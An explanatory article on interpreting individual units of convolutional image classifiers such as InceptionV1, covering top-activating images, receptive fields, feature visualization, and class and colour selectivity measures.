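# Interpreting units in convolutional networks from the images that most activate them

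## Convolutional units and the images that activate them

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which applies many small filters to the output of the layer below. Training sets the numbers inside the filters, and the finished network has no labels for what each filter detects. The simplest way to find out is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that give a chosen filter its highest output. If the top nine all show dogs' faces, that suggests the filter has something to do with dogs' faces. Researchers have interpreted image networks this way since 2013. A 2024 review, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, still ranks this method, together with the related method of generating an image from scratch, as the most prominent approach to interpreting single neurons.

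Much of the literature concerns one network, InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It won the classification task in that year's competition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The 2012 ImageNet training set has 1.3 million photographs in 1000 classes, and Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an earlier network on it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. InceptionV1 is small and old by the standards of 2026, and it may not have been typical even in 2014. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", and they were still trying to find out why. Findings about its units may not apply to other networks.

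### Filters and activation maps

InceptionV1 takes an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three numbers for each pixel: red, green and blue. Its first layer has 64 filters. Each is a block of weights 7 pixels wide, 7 high and 3 colours deep, 147 numbers in all. To apply a filter, the network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Then it shifts the filter two pixels along and does the same again, until the filter has crossed the whole picture. This operation is *convolution*, and the size of the shift is the *stride*. In symbols, a filter $c$ with weights $w_c$ and constant $b_c$ produces at position $(i,j)$ the value

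$$a_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_c + \sum_{u,v,d} w_c(u,v,d)\; x(si+u,\; sj+v,\; d)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $d$ runs over its channels (here the three colours) and $s$ is the stride. The grid of values $a_c$ is the filter's *activation map* for that image. In the first layer it measures 112 by 112, half the width of the image, because the filter moves two pixels at a time. A high value means that the patch at that position matches the pattern in the weights. Since the weights stay the same everywhere, a filter that detects a vertical edge detects it in any part of the picture.

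The next layer takes the 64 maps as input, like an image with 64 colour channels, so its filters can respond to combinations, such as an edge with a patch of orange beside it. Some layers are followed by a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and halves the width of the grid.

A *unit* is one learned filter applied at every position, so it has one activation map per image. The terms "channel", "feature map" and "neuron" are also used for the same thing. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a neuron, the filter at a single position, from a channel, the filter at all positions. Most of the pictures in the article are of channels, even where the text refers to neurons.

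InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, which later work labels conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "Inception modules" follow. Each module applies filters of three widths (1, 3 and 5 grid positions) to the same input, adds a pooling branch, and stacks the resulting maps. In the module mixed4a, this gives 512 units, of which 192 have width 1, 208 have width 3, 48 have width 5 and 64 come from the pooling branch. Szegedy and colleagues numbered the modules 3a to 5b, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) and related articles use the names mixed3a to mixed5b. The digit changes each time a pooling step halves the grid, and the letter gives a module's order among those with the same digit. So mixed4c is the third module on the 14 by 14 grid, where each unit has 196 values per image.

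### How much of the image a unit can cover

A value in the first layer depends on a patch 7 pixels wide. A value one layer up depends on several first-layer values, which together cover a wider patch, and so on up the stack. The part of the input that can affect a unit's value at one position is its *receptive field*. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a stack of $L$ layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

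$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each layer adds its filter width less one, counted in steps, and a step is worth more pixels the more strides lie beneath it. In InceptionV1 the first layer gives 7 pixels. The pooling step after it has width 3 and adds 2 steps of 2 pixels, which makes 11. The 3-wide convolution in conv2d2 adds 2 steps of 4 pixels (19), the next pooling step another 2 of 4 (27), and the widest filters in mixed3a add 4 steps of 8 pixels, for a receptive field of 59. Continuing through the widest branch of every module gives the last column here:

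| Layer | Grid | Units | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 427 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 587 |
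| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1024 | 715 |

By mixed4b the widest receptive field is already larger than the 224-pixel image, but in practice a unit's value depends on a smaller area. Units in the narrower branches have smaller fields (107 pixels across for a width-1 unit in mixed4a, against 171 for a width-5 unit), and pixels near the centre of the field affect the unit's value more because they have more paths to it through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence has a bell-shaped profile and is concentrated in a fraction of the theoretical field. Even so, for a unit in the middle of the network, the position of the highest value in its activation map is only a rough guide to which pixels produced it.

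### From edges to objects

*Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the usual account: early layers detect edges and simple textures, later layers detect more complex textures and patterns, and the last convolutional layers detect objects and parts of objects. InceptionV1 fits this account fairly well.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the network's first 1,056 units, through layer mixed3b, into families. Most units in conv2d0 respond either to an edge at one orientation or to a contrast between two colours. Some units in conv2d1 respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 respond to lines, and others respond to tiny curves and corners. Mixed3a has units for larger curves, small circles, triangles, eyes and the absence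 of colour. Mixed3b has units for the boundaries of objects, for very small heads, and for fur that parts like hair on a scalp, the last probably partly because ImageNet contains so many dogs. The families are groupings for convenience, and the researchers spent only a few minutes on many of the units.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes units in the layers that follow. In mixed4a, it notes units that respond to dog eyes, bookshelves and rivets; in mixed4b, billiard balls, and trees in front of sky and ground; and in mixed4c, wheels, palm trees, houses and dogs on leashes. Mixed4d has units that respond to animal snouts and snake heads, as well as the first units that respond to several unrelated things. Many units in mixed4e distinguish particular animal species, though others still respond to textures such as ice cream and bread, and one responds to both sombreros and satellite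 dishes. By mixed5b, the pictures are mostly "nonsensical collages".

The appendix recommends that beginners start with mixed4c, which is in the middle of the network. There is little left to explain about an edge detector, and layers near the output match the class labels so closely that describing their contents adds little to the labels. The layers in between represent things that a person can often name but that no label mentions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows eyes, leaves and water in mixed4c, each of which serves many classes. Sand and water are still separate in that layer, and both count towards the class "sandbar"; by mixed5b they are combined. In mixed4d, the class "fireboat" can be broken down into windows, a crane and water. Explaining how the network gets from pixels to "fireboat" therefore requires knowing what those intermediate units respond to.

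### Which images, where in them, and what pattern

A unit's *top images* are the images in a dataset that activate it most. They are real photographs, so they are examples of the unit responding to the kind of input the network was built for, and they also contain whatever else was in the frame.

*Pixel attribution* assigns each pixel or region of a single image a share of the unit's activation, to locate the cause within the image. These shares can be drawn over the image in colour as a heatmap, or saliency map. Most saliency maps explain the network's final classification, but the same calculation can start from a unit in an intermediate layer.

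A *feature visualization* is an artificial image that an optimisation procedure has adjusted, usually starting from random noise, until it activates the unit strongly. It shows what pattern is enough to drive the unit when no photographer has chosen the surroundings. Older papers also use the term for other things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert complain mildly that some authors had used it for attribution, and Zeiler and Fergus used it to label a display of top images.

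### From cat cells to the top nine

Physiologists were looking for images that excite single cells long before convolutional networks existed. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of a cat, playing each cell's firing over a loudspeaker while they presented light and dark spots. The cells stayed silent. Then, after several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into the apparatus and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as *The life of the cortical column* recounts from Hubel's memoir. The dot itself had little to do with the response. *Wider Than the Sky* explains that cells in this area respond to lines at particular angles. Later experiments could likewise mistake the image presented for the feature that caused the response. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) published their study of such cells as *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate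 cortex*. Later work on monkeys found single neurons in the temporal lobe that respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other shapes, the usual criterion given in *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*.

Physiologists call the images that most excite a cell its preferred stimuli. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents a unit's top images as the same idea applied to artificial networks. A network is easier to study than an animal because a researcher can show it a million photographs and record every unit.

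The first displays of the images that most activate units in large convolutional networks date from late 2013. Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units from layers 2 to 5 of an eight-layer ImageNet network and showed the nine patches from the validation images that most activated each unit. Beside each patch they showed a reconstruction of the structure that had caused the activation, made by running the activation backwards through the network. Showing nine patches became customary, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine may reflect only one of several kinds of thing that strongly activate a unit.

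In the same month Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, treated single units as if they were object detectors. They computed a unit's activation on about 10 million rectangular regions cut from images, sorted the regions by activation, removed overlapping ones and displayed the top 16. One unit responded to red blobs, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The second pairing makes some visual sense, since two eyes and a nose are dark dots on a pale ground, but it would be hard to guess from the dog pictures alone.

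A month later came an objection to the whole exercise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the method down as a formula,

$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\; \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images the network did not train on, $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$, and $e_i$ picks out the $i$-th of them. Then they replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, a random mixture of all the units in the layer, and looked at the images that scored highest on that. These images had as much in common as the single units' images did. If a random mixture looks just as meaningful, a tidy row of top images is weak evidence that the unit is a natural thing to study. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later found the case less stark: in their experience random directions often seem interpretable,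 though less often than single units do.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, December 2014) showed the five images that most activated each unit and marked the region where the unit's activation exceeded a threshold. Many units in the scene-recognition network corresponded to a type of object, but 115 units in the last convolutional layer did not.

### The dog and the tennis ball

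Marking a region was an attempt to resolve an ambiguity about what a unit responds to, which top images alone cannot settle. *Learned Features* gives the example of a unit whose top images show a dog and a tennis ball. Suppose all nine were also taken on a lawn. The unit may respond to the dog, the ball, the grass, or something less easily named, such as a fuzzy texture that fur and felt share. It may also need two of these together, which is plausible because mixed4c has units that respond to dogs only when they are on leashes.

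If people mostly photograph tennis balls with dogs, and dogs on lawns, collecting more top images does not help much to identify which of these activates a unit, because the next fifty pictures will contain the same combination. The unit's receptive field does not settle the question either, because in layer mixed4c it can cover the entire photograph.

Zeiler and Fergus report real cases of both halves of the example. The nine patches that most activated one of their layer 5 units seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions suggested that the unit responded to grass in the background, which a person looking for the subject of each photograph would have overlooked. In another test, they slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. Its activity fell when the square hid the dog's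 face, so in that photograph the unit was responding to the face. The classifier as a whole also responded to the ball, since its most probable label changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible.

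## Collecting the top images

A unit has no single fixed set of top images. Which photographs come out on top depends on the dataset, on how each activation map becomes one number, and on how many pictures the researcher keeps. The procedure itself is short:

1. Choose a dataset, usually the ImageNet training or validation photographs.
2. Run every image through the network and take the unit's activation map.
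3. Reduce each map to one score, such as its highest value or its mean.
4. Sort the images by score.
5. Remove near-duplicates, so that two frames from the same photo shoot do not fill two places.
6. Keep the first nine or so, and crop each one around the position where the map peaks.

Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, applied a version of this to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in later work. They scored each validation image by the highest value in the unit's map, kept the top nine images, and cropped each to the receptive field of the peak. Nguyen and colleagues consider the need to test many images a drawback of the method, but one pass of an image through the network produces the maps of every unit. Scoring the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for the 512 units of mixed4c produces about 26 million numbers, or roughly 100 megabytes.

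### The maximum or the mean

Suppose a unit in mixed4c, whose maps have 14 × 14 = 196 positions, responds to two photographs. In image A, one position has the value 50 and the rest are zero, so the maximum is 50 and the mean is 50/196, or about 0.26. In image B, 98 positions have the value 10 and the rest are zero, so the maximum is 10 and the mean is 980/196, or 5. A's maximum is five times B's, but B's mean is almost twenty times A's, so the two measures rank the images in opposite orders.

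Image A might show a garden with a small bird in one corner, and image B a lawn. Ranking by maximum therefore favours small objects, while ranking by mean favours textures and backgrounds that spread over the frame. The mean also favours close-ups. Image A would match B's mean if about 20 of its positions reached 50, which could happen if the photographer had been closer to the bird.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) draws a similar contrast between the maximum and the sum. The sum ranks images in the same order as the mean when all the maps are the same size. Images with a high sum are likely to show the pattern in several places. Images with a high maximum can be harder to interpret, because the pattern may occupy only a small region. If the maps still contain negative values, these can cancel positive ones in the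 sum and push a good example down the list.

The better score depends on the purpose. ResNet-50 averages each map from its last convolutional stage before classifying the image, so for those units the mean is exactly what the rest of the network receives. A mid-level unit passes on its whole map, and each value in that map comes from applying the filter at one position, so the maximum shows more directly which pattern the filter matches. Computing both adds almost no work. If the images with the highest maximum show dogs on grass and those with the highest mean show empty lawns, grass is a better guess than dogs for what the unit detects.

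Synthetic images can likewise be optimised to activate the unit at one position or across the whole map. The *Feature Visualization* appendix suggests also trying the single position from mixed4c onwards, where the patterns become more complex.

### Full images and crops

Cropping to the receptive field works well in early layers, where the field is small and the crop removes nearly everything the unit could not have responded to. In mixed4c, the widest field covers the entire photograph when the peak is at the centre of the grid, and still covers about half of it when the peak is in a corner. Where the field extends past the edge of the photograph, the crop has a blank border, which is why some of the pictures by Chu and colleagues have grey margins.

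Useful crops for mid-level units are therefore smaller than the theoretical receptive field. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which presents a method for naming units automatically, uses patches cut from the region where each activation map is highest. A tight crop helps when a small object in a busy scene caused the peak, but it can also remove something the unit needs, such as the leash for a unit that responds only to dogs on leashes. A full image keeps the leash but also includes unrelated objects. When Chu and colleagues traced the activation of one channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 back to the pixels, it seemed to come from suit collars, although the channel's top nine images, all of men in suits, might have suggested weddings. Showing the full image beside the crop avoids having to choose between them.

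Cropping around the peak makes less sense for images ranked by mean activation. Image B has 98 positions with equally high activation, so the crop would show an arbitrary patch of lawn.

### How many images, and from which set

Using nine images per unit is mostly a custom, although people do predict a unit's responses better from nine reference images than from one. A hundred images give a better idea of whether a pattern persists, and are enough to sort into groups. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* clusters each unit's crops and describes each cluster separately, so a unit that responds to two kinds of thing can have two descriptions. For some units, the strongly activating crops have no consistent pattern.

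Collecting a fixed number of images also hides how quickly the activations fall. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) plots the activations of the 400 highest-ranked images for selected units. Some units respond to almost every image, while others respond strongly to the first few and weakly to the rest. The paper divides each image's activation by the unit's maximum, keeps the images above a set fraction, up to a limit, and averages them into one picture. A simpler precaution is to print the activation beside each image. If the ninth image's activation is only 40% of the first's, the ninth may be there for a different reason.

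The choice between training and validation images matters more for a hundred pictures than for nine. A single class can fill the top hundred from the training set, which has about 1,300 images per class, but not from the validation set, which has 50. The training set is also 26 times larger, so it usually contains images that activate the unit more strongly. However, the network learned from those images, so a strong response to one may partly reflect memorisation. Validation images, which Zeiler and Fergus used, seem the better default unless the unit responds to something rare.

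### A dataset full of dogs

About 120 of the 1000 ImageNet classes are breeds of dog. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that "dog" was the most common automatic label in a version of ResNet-50, assigned to over 146 of 2,048 units. Many of these labels may be right, since telling 120 breeds apart probably takes a lot of units. But with so many dog images in the dataset, dogs would appear among the top images even of units with no special connection to dogs.

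Suppose a unit responds equally to dog fur and teddy-bear plush, and each of the 120 dog classes and the one teddy-bear class supplies the same number of strongly activating photographs. The top nine photographs will then all show dogs about 93% of the time. Collecting more images barely helps, because even the top hundred would contain less than one teddy bear on average.

*Feature Visualization* gives a real example of this. The dataset examples for unit 143 in mixed4a are consistent with the unit responding to dog fur, but they include a spoon whose texture and colour are similar enough to fur to activate it. The spoon is better evidence about the unit than another dog would be, though it is easy to dismiss as a mistake.

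One partial remedy is to allow only one image per class in the top row. Another is to repeat the search on a second dataset with a different mix of subjects, such as photographs of places. Both can find only existing images, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the space of possible images is so vast that many informative ones will be missing from any collection.

### Below the top of the ranking

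A unit may activate most strongly on photographs in which its activation does not affect the network's answer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* proposes ranking images by relevance, the share of a class score that a backward calculation assigns to the unit. In VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, the top images by activation for unit 361 in one layer suggested white strokes. The top images by relevance showed lettering, including faint watermarks that the network was using as evidence for classes such as "safe", "whistle" and "can opener". The network also used the unit to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

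Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect the top images account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and in its loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) on the ImageNet validation images. The impact $I_k(x)$ of unit $k$ on image $x$ is the average of the two changes, each expressed as a fraction of the network's total, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means the unit helped. They then sorted the $N$ images by the unit's mean activation and calculated what share of the total impact, ignoring signs, came from the top fraction $\beta$:

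$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |I_k(x_j)|}$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the image with the highest activation. If every image mattered equally, the result would be $\beta$ itself. The averages were:

| Top images | Share of dataset | First layer | Last stage | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
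| 1,000 | 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The top 15 images account for about a quarter of one percent of the unit's total activation, which is more than eight times their 0.03% share of the dataset. The small total is weaker evidence against relying on top images than it may seem, because 15 images out of 50,000 could account for a large share only if the unit barely responded to the others. If the weaker activations came from the same kind of content as the strong ones, nine pictures would still be enough to describe the unit well.

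A more serious problem is that a unit can respond to different content at different activation strengths. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum into eight equal bands and plotted which classes appeared in each. Unit 140 in the last stage responded to birds in every band, but the types of bird varied. Unit 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones, which its top nine images would not reveal.

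Those two units were chosen as examples. Oikarinen and Weng described every unit in the last stage as a weighted sum of concepts, such as some amount of "dog" plus some amount of "pet", and used a model trained on images and text to predict the unit's activation on 10,000 held-out images. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for labels from CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method that draws on the top 100 images, and 0.09 for descriptions from MILAN, which draws on the top 15. Part of the gap may come from length, because the weighted sums used nearly five concepts per unit and the other methods used a single description. Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation, so the weighted sums left most of the units' behavior undescribed.

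The remedy is to sample images from the whole range of activations. It works well to divide the range into bands of equal width and take the same number of images from each, because the top band may hold only a handful of images and the bottom one most of the dataset. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* is a 2021 article on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for the article to plot what units responded to at different activation strengths. He found that a unit sometimes responds to a different kind of content at strong activations than at medium ones.

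Sampling images at different activation strengths does not always separate the concepts a unit responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that some language model units that respond to several concepts have a distinct activation range for each one, but in other units the ranges overlap completely. If an image unit's ranges also overlap completely, every band will contain the same mixture of concepts.

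The sample should also include the images that activate the unit least. If a supposed dog unit stays at zero on an image of a dog, that is evidence against the label. Many images will tie at zero, but they can still be ranked by their values before the network sets negative values to zero. Cammarata found that these negative values are often interpretable too.

### Public browsers of units

Several websites have let people view top images without running a network. The best known, OpenAI's *Microscope*, opened in April 2020 and covered eight or nine vision networks (the launch post gives both numbers), including InceptionV1. For each unit, it had synthetic images, photographs that activated the unit strongly, and plots of the unit's responses to families of synthetic images, according to InfoQ (2020). Each unit also had its own link, so a researcher who believed that unit 447 in mixed4c detects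 cars, and is built from a wheel detector and a window detector in mixed4b, could link to all three units and let others check.

Microscope appears to be offline, although OpenAI's announcement of it is still up. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) describes it as unavailable and calls its absence a "critical reproducibility gap". Bocini built a replacement that covers 2,560 units in one layer of CLIP. Each unit has up to 100 top images, a 9 by 9 heatmap of where the activation occurs, and the distribution of its activations. The underlying *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* mixes training and validation photographs, but each file name records the split, rank and activation, so a reader can separate the two sets and see how steeply the activations fall.

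A 2026 browser for InceptionV1 shows ten ImageNet photographs per unit in order of activation, each as a full image and as a crop of the region most responsible for the activation. It also shows a synthetic image for each unit. Youngjin Shin's *Feature Visualization* playground covers more than 1,500 units of the same network with synthetic images only. Seeing the weaker activations of an InceptionV1 unit still requires running the network over a dataset.

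## Animal faces, colours and backgrounds in the top images

Many units in the middle layers of ImageNet networks have top images that show dogs. Other units have top images that share only a colour, or a kind of background such as grass or open water. The best-known examples come from networks built between 2012 and 2015. Researchers named most of these units by looking at their top images, so each name is a guess about one unit in one network.

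### Faces and parts of faces

Besides InceptionV1's units for dog eyes (mixed4a) and animal snouts (mixed4d), the appendix to *Feature Visualization* names units for primates (mixed4d) and cat fur (mixed4e). Even a name that looks exact can be too narrow, since a turtle-shell unit in mixed4e also responds to fretted instruments, perhaps because both have a pattern of ridges.

Unit 240 in mixed4a may respond to whole faces or only to snouts. Its top images show animals' faces, but the image that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised for it in *Feature Visualization* suggests snouts. Their caption reads "Animal faces—or snouts?" Photos of a face with the snout hidden, or of a snout with the eyes out of frame, would help distinguish the two, but people seldom take such photos.

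*Peeking inside Convnets*, a blog post from about 2016, describes a similar case in VGG-S, a 2014 network with five convolutional layers. Among crops from 100,000 ImageNet images, the ones that most activated a unit in the fifth layer showed dogs. An image optimised to activate the same unit showed the characteristic pattern on a dog's muzzle and little else.

The author counted about 50 dog-related units among the 512 in that layer, and only one that clearly responded to cats. This imbalance roughly follows the labels, since about 120 ImageNet classes are dogs and only five are domestic cats. Human faces get less detail. The optimised image for the layer's collar unit has what the author calls a "spooky flesh-colored blob" in place of a face. Hardly any ImageNet classes are kinds of people, so classification may not have required more detail, although the author also suspects that the optimisation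 produced the blob.

Another ImageNet network does have a unit that responds strongly to human faces. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied a version of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The nine images that most activated unit 151 of its fifth convolutional layer all show human faces, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that the unit also responds to lions' faces. The top nine images for unit 2 in the same layer include dogs' faces but no flowers, yet the unit responded to flowers on a blanket in another photograph. Its optimised images show some of this response.

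Nguyen and colleagues also searched for such variety systematically. They took the 1,000 validation images that most activated each unit, grouped similar images into clusters, and optimised a separate image starting from the average of each cluster. The optimised images hardly differed between clusters in the first two layers. From the third layer on they began to differ in pose and colour, and in higher layers in the number and kind of things shown, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches at a distance. Labelling a unit with those two clusters "ostrich face" would omit its response to the pairs of ostriches.

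A program can count how many classes a unit's top images come from. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, turn this count into a *class selectivity index*,

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of top images, here 100, and $M$ is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a chosen share of their total activation. They set the share to 100%, so $M$ is simply the number of classes present. The index is 1 if all the images come from one class and 0 if they all come from different classes. In VGG-M, a close relative of VGG-S, about 5% of the units in the third layer were quite selective. In the fifth layer, more than half scored above 0.6, which means that their top 100 images came from about 40 classes or fewer, and a fifth of the units drew on fewer than 20. There were a few specialists earlier on, including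 a digital-clock unit in the second layer.

The index depends on the number of labels, though, and a face unit's top images can have many. If the top 100 images of a dog-face unit came from 60 breeds, the unit would score (100 − 60)/99, or 0.40, even though every image showed a dog's face. A ladybird unit would score close to 1 because nearly all its images would share one label. To find general subjects such as dogs, Rafegas and colleagues also look up the labels in WordNet, the hierarchical dictionary from which ImageNet took its classes, and check whether a broader term covers them.

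Units can also be studied in combination. The *activation atlas* of InceptionV1, published in 2019, uses the values of all the units in a layer at one random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs. A program arranges these million lists of values on a plane so that similar lists are close together. It then divides the plane into a grid, averages the lists in each cell, and optimises an image to match each average. Each picture in the atlas therefore represents a typical combination of units.

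The atlas for mixed4a has a vague region of mammals. By mixed4b, animals and people are separated, with some fruit and other food between them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the regions in mixed4c as "peninsulas". The animal heads there are still mostly generic mammal parts (eyes, fur and noses), with few signs of separate species. Animals' backs appear further down the map, followed by their legs and feet.

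The people in mixed4c are more surprising because few classes describe people. Their region contributes to classes for things that people hold, wear or do, such as "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". Perhaps the network distinguishes people from animals because a hammer is more likely in a picture that includes a person. The synthetic people all have similar skin colour, which, according to the article, probably reflects the training photographs.

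The distance between two regions of the atlas depends partly on the layout's settings, and similar features can land in different places in the atlases of two layers, so the distance between animals and people on the page is not a measurement. The atlas also averages away the individual units, so it gives no evidence that any one unit in mixed4b responds to people and ignores animals.

### Measuring colour

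It is hard to judge from a row of nine crops how much their colour matters. Rafegas and colleagues work instead from their averaged picture of a unit's top crops, which they call the *neuron feature*:

$$\mathrm{NF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j I_j$$

Here $I_j$ is the $j$-th crop and $w_j$ is its activation as a fraction of the unit's maximum. The cut-offs were 100 crops and 70% of that maximum. Each crop covers the receptive field of the position where the unit peaked, so the pattern the unit detects tends to fall in the same place in each crop. Averaging keeps the pattern and blurs whatever varies around it. In VGG-M, where the receptive field grows from 7 pixels in the first layer to 139 in the fifth, the averages show recognisable dogs' faces, human faces, cars and flowers.

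For some units the average is only a blur, because the crops have little in common pixel by pixel. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that these units help to represent things jointly with other units. But a unit that detected a texture, or an object at any angle, could also have a blurred average, even if its top images were very consistent.

The *colour selectivity index* starts from the neuron feature. It describes each pixel's colour with one number for brightness and two for hue, one on a red–green axis and one on a blue–yellow axis. It then finds the direction $\mathbf{v}$ in which the colours of the neuron feature vary most, and compares it with the grey axis $\mathbf{b}$, which runs from dark to light:

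$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}\right)$$

A neuron feature with black and white stripes varies only in brightness, so the angle is 0 degrees and the index is 0. Orange spots on blue of the same brightness give an angle of 90 degrees and an index of 1. If brightness and hue vary equally, the index is 0.5. Pixels where the crops agree get more weight, so a small area of consistent colour still counts.

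By this measure, about 40% of the units in the first layer of VGG-M were colour-selective, 30% in the second, and around 20% in the deeper layers. We would expect this decline if the network gradually learned to ignore accidental colours, such as the paint on a car. But a fifth is still a lot for a property that, according to Rafegas and colleagues, many people in computer vision considered dispensable. One colour-selective unit in the fourth layer, for example, responded to red mushrooms.

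They also tested the network's dependence on colour directly by converting a subset of ImageNet images to greyscale. The network's first choice was wrong for 51.1% of the greyscale images, up from 27.5% in colour, and the right answer was missing from its top five for 26.4%, up from 10.1%. This shows that VGG-M relies on colour, but it probably overstates how much colour is needed to recognise objects, because the network was trained on colour photographs. A network trained on greyscale ones might do considerably better.

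The index's main weakness is that it measures the colour of the pictures rather than the unit's response to colour. If most fire engines in a dataset are red, a unit that responds only to the outline of a fire engine will have a red neuron feature. Conversely, a unit that responds to any vivid colour will get a low score because its red, green and blue crops average to grey. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* (2023) notes the method's assumption that a filter has the same colour properties as the average of its top crops.

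The same research group also defined a second index, which fixes both of these errors. It runs the top crops through the network again in greyscale and measures how much activation disappears:

$$\alpha_{\text{grey}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w'_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w'_j$ is the activation for the grey version of crop $j$, on the same scale as $w_j$. If the crops average 0.80 in colour and 0.56 in grey, the index is 0.30. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) counts a unit above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and one below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. The fire-engine unit would now score close to zero, because the outline survives the conversion, and the unit for vivid colours would score high. However, greyscale can also remove shapes. A red berry on a green leaf of equal brightness vanishes when both turn the same grey, so a unit that detects the berry's outline could seem to depend on colour.

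*Color for object recognition* (2021) avoids some of this by changing colours instead of removing them. For units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, it takes the patches of ImageNet training images that activated each unit most, divides each patch into segments of similar colour, and varies the hue and strength of colour in each segment separately. The hues that units responded to were spread broadly around the colour circle in early layers, but fell mainly along an axis from blue to orange in late layers. Images that strongly activated colour-sensitive units were also more likely to be misclassified after their colours changed.

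The blue–orange axis may be related to the subjects of the photographs. According to *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, objects in scenes tend to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds. Orange would then be a useful sign of an object, and blue of sky or water. This correlation also makes the top images harder to interpret, because a unit that responds to warm colours and one that responds to animals' faces could both have brown dogs among their top images.

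Changing a hue usually changes its brightness as well. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), which examines how such a network divides hues into categories, used coloured stimuli with this problem. Repeating the experiment with varied brightness produced similar but not identical category borders. A colour preference found at only one brightness level should also be tested at others.

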